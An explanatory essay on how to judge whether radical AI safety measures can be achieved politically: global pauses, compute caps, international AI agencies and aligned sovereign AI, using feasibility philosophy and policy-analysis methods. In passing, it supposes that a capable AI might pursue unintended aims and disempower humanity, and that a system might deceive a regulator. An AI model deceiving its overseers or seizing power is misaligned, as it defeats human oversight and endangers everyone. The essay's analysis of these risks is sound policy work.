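# How to judge the political feasibility of radical AI safety strategies

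## Which proposals are at issue, and why does their feasibility need judging?

A proposal is politically feasible to the extent that the people and institutions that would have to act could bring it about and keep it in place. Judging feasibility matters for any large reform, but especially in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent advanced AI from causing great harm. Some of the measures its researchers and campaigners recommend would require political action on a scale that governments have rarely managed, such as halting the most advanced AI development in every country at once, or giving a machine a broad mandate to act for humanity.

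These measures concern frontier AI (the most capable general AI systems at a given time) and especially superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field).

### Chips, developers and the fear of losing control

Developers make frontier AI by training a neural network. A program works through vast amounts of data and adjusts the network's billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs improve. Researchers measure the computation this takes ("compute") in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, a four followed by 24 zeros. Training on that scale takes thousands of specialised chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars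 each, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026).

Very few firms can make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, the Dutch company ASML alone builds the lithography machines that the most advanced factories need, and three firms make the necessary memory. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues in *Chapter 8* of the essay *Keep the Future Human* that this makes control conceivable. Software costs almost nothing to copy and crosses borders freely, but large amounts of computing hardware, like enriched uranium, are scarce and hard to produce.

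Ownership is concentrated too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, mostly rent their chips from cloud companies. According to later Epoch figures, which the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) cites in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, the United States acquired 72 percent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022, and China about 10 percent.

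China lags much less in finished models than in hardware. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes on current trends that American models are about seven months ahead, and Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause without China would gain around six months. The campaign group PauseAI, in *The Feasibility of a Pause*, describes China as "pretty far behind", so that a ban in the United States, or even in California alone, would stop cutting-edge development for a while. The size of the lag determines how many governments have to consent to a halt. PauseAI's position is hard to sustain on the recent figures, and a lasting halt would need the consent of both the Chinese and American governments from near the start.

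People propose such a halt mainly because they fear losing control of AI. Training sets a model's weights automatically, so nobody writes its goals into it line by line, and developers can interpret only parts of the result. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, infer that a sufficiently capable system could well pursue aims its makers never intended, and could disempower humanity permanently. Researchers use the term "alignment" for the task of preventing this. MIRI is at the pessimistic end of the field, but the worry extends well beyond it. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, most respondents at top AI conferences put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction below 10 percent if AI comes to outperform humans at every task, but 38 percent put it at 10 percent or higher.

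### Four families of proposal

A global pause is an agreed halt to the development of more capable frontier AI in all the states able to pursue it. The most fully worked-out text is the MIRI draft, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition whose members forbid large training runs and some AI research, and open their chips to inspection. Companies could keep running existing models but could not train better general ones, possibly for decades. Legislators have begun to take up the underlying aim. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports bills against superintelligent AI in the United States and Britain.

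A compute cap is a legal ceiling on the computation used to train an AI system. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a cap with two thresholds. States would prohibit any system trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, whether for civilian or military use. Between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would have to show that they follow suitable safeguards, such as outside audits and risk assessments. Governments would report where large concentrations of advanced chips are and meet every year to revise the limits.

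A cap differs from a pause, though readers easily confuse the two because the MIRI draft also contains a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. Finke points out that a ceiling alone would not pause AI development, since better data and algorithms would keep improving the models beneath it. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the operations needed for a given level of capability fall threefold each year. If that continued, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would fit under a 10^24 ceiling in a little over four years. A cap might slow the search for better algorithms somewhat, but *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), which estimates how many past innovations developers could have found under various caps, concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow it dramatically. MIRI therefore adds limits on research, which make its proposal more effective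 but also harder to win support for. To address the same problem, Miotti proposes lowering the ceiling over time.

An international AI agency is a body that states set up to inspect, license or itself carry out advanced AI development. One model for it is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Miotti notes that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, expressed support in 2023 for a similar AI body. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is the most detailed blueprint of this kind. It describes an International Superintelligence Agency with an assembly of all members, a technical staff and a council of fifteen, a structure taken from the organisation that polices the ban on chemical weapons. The five permanent members of the UN Security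 Council would each have a seat on the council but not their usual veto, since a simple majority could order an inspection of a suspect site. The agency's head could change the FLOP limits immediately, but the change would need the council's approval to last more than thirty days.

The other model is CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, whose member states jointly pay for machines that few could afford alone. In 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed an AI counterpart, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. Unlike CERN, which has never had to stop others from doing physics, MAGIC would have to keep everyone else from doing the same work. *Taking control* (2023) includes enforcing a global compute cap among its duties. Governments would therefore have to accept intrusive inspections as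 well as pay for a laboratory, and companies would have to give up their most valuable line of work.

An aligned sovereign is a very capable AI that has the right goals and acts on a broad mandate without asking for approval at each step. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used "sovereign" in roughly this sense in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in contrast to systems that only answer questions or carry out one command at a time. Ten years earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had proposed a goal for such a system called coherent extrapolated volition, under which it would do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. The developer faces a very hard technical problem, because the goals have to be right before the system has power. Governments would not have to sign a treaty, but they would have to allow the plan to go ahead or fail to stop it, and whether that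 takes it out of politics is disputed.

### What "pause" meant in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. A draft bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office (2026) still quotes the letter. A few months after it was published, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a written debate about pausing. The blogger Scott Alexander recounts in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* that the participants all thought AI dangerous but could not agree on what a pause was, whether it could work, or whether it would make things better. The organisers found no one to defend the letter's six-month pause, though many participants had signed the letter. Alexander sorted the versions of a pause that people did have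 in mind.

| Version | What stops, and for how long | Who would have to act | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pause | Training of the largest models, for six months or somewhat more | The AI companies | Chips keep improving, so progress jumps when the pause ends |
| Surgical pause | Training just short of dangerous capability, for as long as the leader's margin over rivals lasts | In principle, the leading laboratory alone | Nobody may know where the danger begins or how large the margin is |
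| Regulatory pause | New frontier models, until a regulator is ready to vet them | A national government, with pressure on other countries | A capable system might deceive the regulator |
| Total stop | All frontier development, perhaps for decades | Nearly every government | Training eventually becomes possible on ordinary computers |

In 2023, "a pause" could mean anything from one company's decision to a near-universal treaty, so the question of whether it was feasible could mean just as many things. David Manheim, who defended the regulatory version, later wrote that the terms had been misleading and that many opponents were against something other than what supporters wanted. Different versions are still being combined in one proposal. The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026 includes both a regulatory pause and a permanent ban on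 superintelligence, according to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sanders's office.

The disagreement was not only about definitions. Nora Belrose opposed every version of a pause and predicted that it would backfire because researchers who care least about safety would move to countries outside the agreement, hidden laboratories would rent computing power abroad, and enforcement would get harder each year as hardware became cheaper. Belrose also thought alignment was going fairly well, so there was less to gain from stopping. Each of these claims needs its own kind of evidence.

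### Possible, good, deliverable

Engineers can judge whether a proposal is technically possible, such as whether inspectors could find a hidden data centre or whether a ceiling on training would hold back capability. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only technical questions like these and set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. Whether the proposal would be good is a separate question, and people who share the same fears can answer it differently. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would forgo useful AI and create some openings for authoritarian abuse, but think it is still worthwhile. Alexander puts the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 percent, but thinks a world that never gets AI is more likely than not to end in catastrophe or deep decline within a century, and so prefers short, carefully designed pauses to a long one.

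People disagree widely about whether politics could deliver it. The MIRI draft holds that the agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it now, but says plainly that the political will does not exist. PauseAI is more hopeful and cites polls in which almost 70 percent of people support a pause and more than 60 percent support an international treaty. These polls matter because elected politicians watch them. But respondents give up nothing by saying yes, and Alexander expects support to fade once a ban reaches people's own laptops and gaming machines. Public surveys are also weak evidence of what the governments in Washington and Beijing would accept from each other.

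The answers affect one another. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that states would be more willing to join if monitoring let permitted work continue, so better engineering can make a proposal more politically feasible. Beliefs about the danger also affect feasibility. Scher and colleagues expect political will to follow once leaders understand the risk, but this forecast about persuasion could be wrong even if MIRI is entirely right about the danger.

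### What a strategist has to weigh

A strategist here is anyone who decides where an organisation's effort should go. Staff time is limited, and so is political capital, the goodwill and influence that people use up when they ask officials for things. A month spent on a global treaty is a month not spent on, say, a national reporting law. The choice between them depends on how much good each would do and on the chance that governments adopt it and then keep it. As a rough formula:

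value = p × [q × B + (1 − q) × C]

Here p is the chance of adoption, q the chance that an adopted measure lasts, B the benefit if it lasts, and C the result if it collapses. C can be negative. A pause that breaks down after a few years may lead to a sudden jump in capability, and may already have made the most careful developers lose their lead.

In an invented example, a treaty has a 5 percent chance of adoption and, if adopted, a 50 percent chance of lasting. It is worth 100 if it lasts and −20 if it collapses, so its expected value is 2. A modest domestic law with a 50 percent chance of passing, an 80 percent chance of lasting, a benefit of 5 and no harm from failure also has an expected value of 2. An unlikely proposal can therefore be worth as much as a much likelier one. But if the treaty's chance of lasting is 30 percent instead of 50, its expected value falls by 60 percent, to 0.8,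 even though its chance of adoption is the same.

PauseAI argues that people should work for a pause even if they think it quite unlikely to succeed, unless they doubt the gravest risks or have a better strategy. Applying the second exception requires some estimate of p and q for both the pause and the alternative. Those estimates also change with time. Scher and colleagues would start with transparency measures and build up to the full agreement, and they want a text ready for when leaders become alarmed. They also warn that chips will spread and become harder to track in the meantime. The political chances of a treaty might therefore improve over the same years in which its technical chances get worse.

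## What does it mean to call a political proposal feasible?

Most philosophers who have worked on the concept distinguish a proposal's feasibility from the chance that governments adopt it, which was p in the rough formula for a proposal's value. They think that something can be perfectly feasible and still have almost no chance of happening, because the people who could do it do not want to. An official who calls a global pause infeasible may therefore mean that governments are unable to stop AI development, that they are able to but will refuse, or only that the drawbacks of stopping would outweigh the benefits. Evidence about one of these claims can leave the others unresolved.

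### Why possibility and likelihood both fail

The broadest definition counts as feasible anything that logic and the laws of nature permit. Brennan and Southwood (2007), in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, reject it with the example of someone who knows no medicine and has to operate on a patient's brain. This person might by luck make exactly the right movements, so success is possible, but nobody would call the operation feasible for them. The definition also doesn't help compare political proposals. It counts a global pause as feasible because a pause would break no law of logic or nature, and for the same reason it counts a pause that every government adopts tomorrow out of goodwill.

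The philosopher David Wiens tightens the standard by asking what is possible with the resources people have now, including their technology, institutions and capacity for motivation as well as their money. Southwood objects in *The feasibility issue*, a survey of the debate, that this still counts extreme luck as feasible, because one person could win ten lotteries in a day with existing resources. Wiens, however, offers the account only as a necessary condition for feasibility. It is also unclear how much the resources may change along the way. In *The Concept of Feasibility*, Guillery imagines a policy that needs more money, which needs a shift in public opinion. A definition that allows only one round of change excludes this policy even when opinion would shift easily, but one that allows any number of rounds again counts a great many unrealistic outcomes as feasible. Many routes to an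 AI treaty also need several rounds of change, from public alarm to national laws to negotiation.

Many theorists deny that "feasible" just means "likely enough". The standard counterexample, from the philosopher David Estlund (2008), is dancing like a chicken in front of your boss, which is easy but which you will almost certainly never do. Carey (2025), in *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility*, explains that many theorists find such cases decisive because a likelihood standard would excuse people from whatever they refuse to do, so a government could escape any duty to sign a treaty by being stubborn enough.

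A few writers define the feasible as what people can achieve without undue cost. Southwood replies that how costly something is and whether anyone can do it are different questions. There is also a bookkeeping reason for a strategist to keep them apart. The costs of a pause already appear in the formula, as deductions from its benefit B, so counting them again under feasibility would penalise the pause twice. (Costs may also make governments less willing to sign, but that is a separate effect.)

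### Success, given a real attempt

Brennan and Southwood propose defining feasibility as "reasonable probability of success conditional upon trying". In their example, a father is so lazy that he will almost certainly stay in bed instead of going to watch his daughter play hockey. Going is still feasible, because he would get there if he tried. A successful operation is not feasible for an untrained surgeon, who would fail even after trying hard. The definition therefore counts every obstacle except the agent's own reluctance.

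*Understanding Political Feasibility* (Lawford-Smith, 2012) also separates feasibility from effort. It points out that putting all one's money on black at a casino is very easy, yet doubles the money slightly less than half the time. A husband who stages his wife's favourite opera to save their marriage may need all his time and resources, but he can do it. On this view, a compute cap is not infeasible just because negotiating one would take up most of a president's term.

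Stemplowska (2016), in *Feasibility*, assumes for the sake of argument that a "reasonable" probability is at least 50 percent, but is open to a higher or lower figure. Any cut-off looks somewhat arbitrary, and a proposal just below it differs very little from one just above.

### Hard constraints, soft constraints and degrees

Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, use two tests. The first is a yes-or-no test that rules out a proposal if bringing about its outcome would violate a hard constraint, which is a limit nobody can change, such as a law of logic or physics. The second measures feasibility by degree, based on soft constraints such as public opinion or an institution's rules, which make success less likely but can change over time. One outcome is more feasible than another if, given these constraints, an agent who tries to bring it about is more likely to succeed.

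Lawford-Smith writes the two ideas as probabilities. Let O be the outcome and A an action that some agent could take:

feasible at all: P(O | A) > 0 for at least one A

degree of feasibility: P(O | A*), where A* is the action that gives O its best chance

The second line uses the best action because we learn little about feasibility from a poor attempt. Someone who can't break a window by staring at it might still break it with a brick, and a vague diplomatic note that gets no reply is weak evidence that a treaty is infeasible.

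Lawford-Smith thinks the second test, which scores feasibility by degree, matters much more than the first, which gives a yes or no. A strict yes-or-no test risks ruling out very good outcomes that people could achieve, and one weak enough to avoid this rules out hardly anything. Scoring by degree avoids the problem because a large benefit can still outweigh a low score, and only a score of zero rules out an outcome regardless of its benefit.

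In AI politics the first test rules out very little. It would exclude a cap that binds every state while leaving each one free to train whatever it likes, because that is a contradiction. But the usual objections to a pause or a cap, such as rivalry between states, the Senate's rules, company lobbying and public indifference, all concern soft constraints. Lawford-Smith sorts the most obvious of these into economic, institutional and cultural constraints. Other limits are absolute for a while, such as a builder's budget. If no inspectorate exists in 2027, there can be no inspections that year, however willing everyone is. Lawford-Smith classes these temporary limits as hard too, but because they can expire, a judgement that rests on one needs to specify the date it applies to.

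Hamlin (2017), in *Feasibility Four Ways*, finds the two tests plausible but suspects that they shift the difficulty to defining "constraint" and "trying". Hamlin adds that actions that are feasible individually may not be feasible together. A government might have enough negotiators and goodwill to conclude either a compute cap or a trade settlement with China in a given year, but not both.

### Getting there and staying there

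Lawford-Smith also distinguishes an outcome's accessibility, whether some action could bring it about, from its stability, whether it would then last. These correspond roughly to p and q in the strategist's formula. A proposal's supporters need both, but an outcome can be high on one and low on the other. Governments might adopt a pause quickly in the panic after an accident and drop it once the panic fades. An international AI agency might be very hard to set up, but hard to abolish once it had its own staff and budget and member states were used to dealing with it.

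Some philosophers would treat an outcome's durability as part of its desirability, not its feasibility. Lawford-Smith includes it in feasibility, arguing that political recommendations always involve a length of time, even if nobody states it. This seems right for AI, since it would be odd to call a six-month pause and MIRI's much longer halt equally feasible just because governments could start both on the same day.

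### Whose attempt counts?

The conditional definition gives an answer only once someone specifies whose attempt it is about. Lawford-Smith ignores that agent's own motivation but counts everyone else's as a soft constraint on what the agent can achieve. It was highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to let North Koreans leave their country, but not very feasible for Australia to take them in, because Australia's plan depended on Kim. Similarly, signing a compute cap may be highly feasible for the Chinese government, while getting China to sign is barely feasible for a campaign group in London. The abstract of *Making sense of feasibility constraints* goes further, criticising the leading accounts for describing constraints from an onlooker's position when guidance for action requires the position of whoever is acting.

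Whether a proposal is feasible therefore depends on who counts as the agent. A hostile Congress is an obstacle if the agent is the American president, but not if the agent is the American government as a whole, because Congress is then part of the agent. Anyone who wants a proposal to look feasible can define the agent more broadly. Similarly, Brennan and Southwood notice that people say "we ought to" when they mean some particular other people, and that the "we" who ought to act may not be the "we" who can. "We could pause AI" often uses "we" in this way.

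Lawford-Smith counts a group as an agent if it has a procedure for making decisions and coordinating its members. A fruit-pickers' union qualifies, but unconnected people who live near the vineyard do not. Stemplowska shows what happens without such a limit, using the proposal that everyone on Earth who is able to should touch their own nose next Tuesday. They would succeed if they all tried, so the conditional definition makes the proposal highly feasible. It is even more feasible by this definition than a football team's plan to score a goal, which takes skill and luck as well as effort. By the same logic, a policy of universal kindness would be a better route to world peace than reforming UN peacekeeping.

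If every state able to develop frontier AI made a sustained attempt to stop, development would very probably stop. A global pause therefore scores very high under a definition of feasibility that assumes everyone will try, even though it is one of the most demanding proposals. An ordinary national licensing law could score lower, because officials can try their best to write one and still get it wrong.

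The problem, according to Stemplowska, is that nobody can say what it would involve for billions of people to try together when they have no means of deciding or communicating. The remedy is to require that each participant be in a position to know how to carry out the joint action, or at least that their own part is needed. For example, two people in separate rooms each have 1,000 numbered buttons and can save a life only by both pressing the same number. Either can press any button, but saving the life is not feasible for them, because neither can know which button to press.

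Governments are much better placed than that. Only a few of them matter, they have diplomats, and a treaty would specify what each one has to do. But they may lack a reason to believe that the others will do their part. Stemplowska discusses a case of Estlund's that is closer to their situation. A patient will die without an operation in which Dr Slice cuts and Dr Patch stitches, and a cut without stitches would make the death more painful. Each doctor is going to play golf whatever the other does, and neither has a good reason to turn up alone. Stemplowska concludes that if the two cannot communicate and each has good reason to expect the other to be absent, saving the patient is not feasible for them. A government that thinks pausing alone would be worse than not pausing is in a similar position, except that it can talk to the other side. Feasibility then depends on whether talks could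 give each side good grounds for confidence in the other, which is more a matter of incentives and verification than of definitions.

Some outcomes may not need a single agent to bring them about. Southwood suggests that democracy might come to Equatorial Guinea as institutions and norms gradually evolve, even if no person or group could bring it about. Limits on AI might spread in the same way, as states copy one another's rules, and anyone who looks only for someone who could make a treaty would overlook this route.

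### "Can't" and "won't"

Estlund's chicken dance example shows that "won't" does not imply "can't". Many of the philosophers want to judge what a person ought to do or whether to blame them, and for that purpose it makes sense to ignore the person's unwillingness. A strategist also needs to know whether the person will act, because if the Chinese leadership could sign a cap but never will, there will be no cap. Lawford-Smith accepts that it would be foolish to rely on an agent to do what is feasible for it when we have no influence over the agent and no reason to expect it to act. The opposite mistake, treating a present refusal as an impossibility, is also common.

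Sometimes it is hard to tell which of the two a case involves. Southwood imagines that the swimmer Michael Phelps has such a severe phobia of jellyfish that he cannot try to rescue someone drowning among them. He would succeed if he tried, so the rescue is feasible under the conditional definition. Many people find that verdict wrong, and Southwood and Gilabert (2016) argue that defenders of the definition cannot explain this reaction away as an error.

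Stemplowska proposes asking whether any conceivable incentive would get the agent to try. Someone who normally cannot approach a spider, but would do it if their child's happiness were at stake, is unwilling rather than unable. Even an incentive that nobody could actually offer, such as immortality, counts. Stemplowska makes an exception for people who refuse because they think an act is wrong, since they could do it even if no bribe would move them. Guillery replies that people can be just as immovable about a project with no moral content.

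Stemplowska's test is extremely generous when applied to governments. Presumably any government would sign a cap if it knew for certain that the next training run would kill everyone, so almost every government counts as unwilling rather than unable. That may be the right result for assigning blame. But to predict anything, a strategist would have to narrow the test to incentives that somebody could offer, or facts that could come to light, before a given date.

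### One concept or several?

Southwood's *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness* argues that people use feasibility claims to settle which options deserve a place in deliberation at all. People then choose among those options on their merits, and the fact that an option is feasible is no argument for it. Because people deliberate to determine what they will do by deciding it, an option qualifies only if a decision could reliably bring it about. Tuvalu, for example, has no business deliberating about whether to resolve the Israel-Palestine conflict single-handedly. For joint action, the parties must also have some prospect of deciding together. One of Southwood's examples is an agreement between the United States and China on the South China Sea, which is not a fitting thing for them to deliberate about if their disagreement is truly intractable.

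Southwood concedes that this account is somewhat empty, since it does not specify which kind of possibility or probability makes an option worth deliberating about. In the American-Chinese case, it shifts the argument to the word "intractable", which is usually what people already disagreed about. But the account does show why carelessly calling an option "infeasible" is harmful. People stop examining an option once they have dismissed it as infeasible, so the mistake is especially likely to persist.

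Carey agrees that feasibility claims do this job but argues that they have other uses. People who have already listed their options still need to judge how feasible each one is in order to choose between them. They also use feasibility claims to assign blame, predict and compare. Strategists mostly need them for prediction and comparison.

Guillery argues that "feasible" has many legitimate meanings, which differ in the facts the speaker holds fixed. For example, a small party that wants participatory democracy may be deciding whether to assemble a coalition in parliament now. It should then plausibly treat public opinion and the electoral system as given, and its goal may well be infeasible. But if the party is deciding whether to campaign to change public opinion, treating opinion as given would assume that the campaign will fail.

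Guillery's account is probably the most useful one for comparing AI proposals, because the facts one holds fixed depend on the decision one faces. A lobbyist choosing what to put before a committee this spring and a foundation planning ten years of public education can give opposite answers about whether a pause is feasible, and both can be right. But Guillery does not say which facts to hold fixed for which decision, so a speaker can still pick the ones that produce the answer they want.

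Guillery also requires that the agent could bring the outcome about through competence rather than freak luck. Suppose a treaty is possible only if a frightening accident changes every government's mind. The treaty is then not feasible for campaigners in this sense, even if they have a text ready, as MIRI recommends. But an estimate of p should still include the chance of the accident. An outcome that is infeasible for an agent can therefore still happen, and a feasible one can be less likely than it looks.

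### "A US-China compute cap by 2030 is infeasible"

If somebody says this at the end of 2026, whether it is true depends first on who is supposed to try. The verdicts below are rough and only show how much the answer can vary.

| Who tries | What trying involves | Main obstacles | Is "infeasible" right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One American senator | Introducing a bill, holding hearings, persuading colleagues | Other senators, the president, the Chinese government | Almost certainly |
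| The American government | Offering China a text that binds both sides equally | The Chinese government's willingness, and time | Unclear without evidence about Beijing |
| Both governments | Negotiating, passing laws and admitting inspectors | Technical work, and time | Probably not |
| Both governments, with their present attitudes held fixed | Whatever they would do anyway | Their own reluctance | Probably |

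The third and fourth rows describe the same governments and the same treaty, so people who argue about whether the cap is feasible may agree on every fact and differ only in which row they have in mind. The third row also depends on treating two rivals as one agent. Their only joint procedure for making decisions is negotiation, so assuming that both try leaves out much of what makes the cap difficult.

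Feasibility also depends on the deadline. "By 2030" leaves about three years, and some of what the governments need does not exist yet. Lawford-Smith gives the example of a person who speaks no Portuguese but can enrol in a class, and so is able to speak it later. Similarly, the two governments could set up an inspectorate in 2027 and use it in 2029, but only if they start early. A 2040 deadline would give them more time to build one, and both countries might have new leaders by then, but a cap might also be harder to enforce.

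"Trying" can mean anything from a speech to years of bargaining. Stemplowska counts only sustained attempts, to rule out failures caused by giving up too early. Guillery raises a problem that also affects Lawford-Smith's formula. If trying meant taking whatever actions would in fact work best, brain surgery would be feasible for the untrained surgeon, since that person can make all the right movements. So trying has to mean pursuing what the agent believes will work. If neither government knows how to monitor the other's chips, assuming that both try doesn't give them that knowledge.

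Finally, the sentence does not specify what sort of cap is meant, including whether it has to survive the next change of government. A ceiling far above any planned training run would be easy to agree on but nearly pointless, while one at 10^24 FLOP would forbid much of what the leading companies do. Southwood describes how people judge one thing infeasible because they are thinking of another. For example, they dismiss a carbon-neutral economy when they have in mind one without higher petrol prices. Similarly, somebody who calls the cap infeasible may be thinking of a cap without inspectors on American soil.

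Before anyone can test such a claim against evidence, the person making it has to settle several questions:

- Who is the agent, and does that agent have some way of reaching a decision?
- What exactly would the agent have to bring about, and which weaker versions would not count?
- By what date, and for how long would it have to last?
- What would count as a serious attempt, and does the agent know how to make one?
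- Which facts is the speaker holding fixed, and could anyone change them before the deadline?
- Is the claim that the agent would try and fail, or that the agent will never try?
- How small does the chance of success have to be before the speaker calls it infeasible?

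## How do policy analysts estimate whether the people with power will agree?

Once someone has said who is supposed to bring a proposal about, and by when, they still have to estimate whether the other people whose support it needs will agree. Policy analysts have worked on methods for this since the late 1960s. Most begin with a list of actors, meaning the people and organisations that could help or obstruct the proposal.

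### Mapping the actors

Majone (1975), in *On the notion of political feasibility*, complained that analysts used "political feasibility" much more loosely than economic or technical feasibility. An analyst who calls a proposal infeasible should be able to name the constraint responsible, which may be a lack of political resources, a limit on how the policy can distribute benefits and costs, or an institution's rules. The right response depends on the constraint. If a compute cap puts too much of its cost on a few powerful companies, compensating them might help, but compensation would not change a Senate voting rule.

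Meltsner (1972), in *Political feasibility and policy analysis*, set out a procedure that analysts still use, roughly as follows:

1. Define the proposal and the policy issue it belongs to.
2. List everyone who might support it, oppose it or stay neutral.
3. Work out what each actor wants and believes, and how much it cares.
4. Record each actor's resources, such as money, formal position, information and political skill.
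5. Identify where the actors will take the decision, for example in a subcommittee or a meeting of department heads.
6. Estimate the support and opposition, and look for bargains that could produce enough support.

The fifth step is easy to neglect. An AI company may have a lot of influence over a Senate committee but almost none over negotiations between the US and China. *Analyzing Political Feasibility* (Webber, 1986) also lists factors that don't belong to any single actor, such as whether the proposal is timely and ideologically consistent.

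Wimmer, de Soysa and Wagner (2003), in *Political Science Tools for Assessing Feasibility and Sustainability of Reforms*, adapted such methods for the evaluation office of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), whose loans often depend on economic reforms that governments then fail to carry out. They advise analysts to pay most attention to the losers, who know immediately what they will lose, while the winners' future gains are harder to see. This imbalance is probably worse for AI limits, because companies could estimate their lost revenue, while the main benefit would be avoiding a catastrophe.

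Wimmer and colleagues also ask how a reform would change the balance of power once in force. A cap might shrink the companies that lobby against it, or give them new allies among customers who want better models. Mapping today's actors therefore gives better evidence about whether governments will adopt a cap than about whether it will last.

### Adding up support and opposition

Some methods turn the map into a number. The political scientists William Coplin and Michael O'Leary devised one in the 1970s called PRINCE. In the version described in GovLoop's *How Do You Analyze Stakeholders?*, a practitioner's blog post, the analyst scores each actor's position from −3 (strong opposition) to +3 (strong support). Power and salience, which is how much the actor cares, each get a score from 0 to 3. The analyst multiplies the three scores for each actor and adds up the results:

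total = sum of (position × power × salience)

Here is the calculation for a treaty that sets a compute cap, with invented scores.

| Actor | Position | Power | Salience | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US president | +2 | 3 | 3 | +18 |
| Opposing senators | −2 | 3 | 1 | −6 |
| China's leadership | +1 | 3 | 2 | +6 |
| Leading AI companies | −2 | 2 | 3 | −12 |
| Chip-making states | +1 | 2 | 1 | +2 |
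| Campaign groups | +3 | 1 | 3 | +9 |
| **Total** | | | | **+17** |

The total is comfortably positive, but the senators can defeat the treaty if at least 34 of them oppose it. In the sum, support from the campaign groups, which have no vote, more than offsets the senators' opposition. Giving the senators a higher power score would not really fix this, because enough support elsewhere can outweigh any finite score, even though it cannot override a veto.

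The total also depends on how the analyst divides up the actors. Listing the campaign groups as two organisations with the same scores would raise it to 26. The scoring also treats strong support as worth exactly three times as much as weak support, which may be wrong. The chip-making states have little effect on the total because they care little about the issue so far, but that would change quickly if a draft treaty restricted which customers their companies could supply.

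PolicyMaker, a computer program that Michael Reich of Harvard introduced in the 1990s, uses similar inputs. The analyst can enter a strategy, such as winning over a hostile group, and the program recalculates the proposal's feasibility. Its manual, *Important Notes about PolicyMaker 5*, warns that the analyst's or client's values can bias the scores, and recommends a team of insiders and outsiders. It also tells users, "Do not confuse your completed analysis with reality." Scores like these are more useful for deciding whom to talk to next than for estimating a treaty's chance of adoption.

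### Asking a panel of experts

Analysts can depend less on one person's judgment by asking several people. Dror (1969), in *The Prediction of Political Feasibility*, proposed using the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Dror defined feasibility partly as a probability distribution for each policy option, and wanted panels to consider different time spans and assumptions. A panel on AI could estimate the probability of a cap by 2030 and by 2040, with and without a serious accident before then.

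Wimmer and colleagues recommend at least 15 experts and three rounds, and count it as an advantage that no opinion leader can dominate the discussion. But Sackman (1974), in the RAND Corporation report *Delphi Assessment*, concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. Experts who see the group's average may move towards it without having learned anything, so their agreement at the end is weak evidence that they are right.

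### Bueno de Mesquita's bargaining model

The American political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita uses expert judgements differently. Experts describe the actors, and a computer model predicts how those actors will pressure one another. *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2011) describes the original model, which dates from the 1980s, and a more complex successor.

In the original, experts place each actor on a line of possible outcomes and estimate its potential influence and its salience. The model then considers every pair of actors. Actor A can challenge B to adopt A's position or leave B alone. If A challenges, B resists with probability s, which is B's salience, and otherwise gives in. If B resists, A wins with probability P, which depends on the two sides' power and on the third parties that support each of them. The expected value to A of a challenge is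 therefore:

s × [P × (value of winning) + (1 − P) × (value of losing)] + (1 − s) × (value of winning)

A challenges B if the expected value of doing so is greater than that of doing nothing. Challenged actors may shift their positions, and the model repeats the process from the new positions.

The newer version adds a fourth input, resolve, which measures whether an actor would rather reach a deal or hold firm. Actors in this version don't know whether their rivals prefer coercion to compromise or would retaliate if coerced, and they revise their beliefs as they bargain.

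An early application concerned a dispute among ten European governments over how many years to wait before applying emission standards to medium-sized cars. Scholz, Calbert and Smith, in *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model*, reprint the inputs. Germany wanted four years, while Britain, France and Italy wanted ten. A much simpler forecast is the average position, weighted by influence and salience:

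forecast = sum of (influence × salience × position) ÷ sum of (influence × salience)

The average for these inputs is 7.4 years. Bueno de Mesquita's model predicted 8.35 years, or 9.05 if the governments were willing to bargain slightly longer. The governments settled on 8.83, so in this case the model was clearly more accurate than the average.

The model's reputation rests mostly on tests by the CIA. Stanley Feder, a former CIA analyst quoted by the Hoover Institution, said that forecasts the model made before the events were accurate 90 percent of the time. Bueno de Mesquita cites the same figure for more than 1,700 cases, but concedes that most published assessments do not explain how they measured accuracy.

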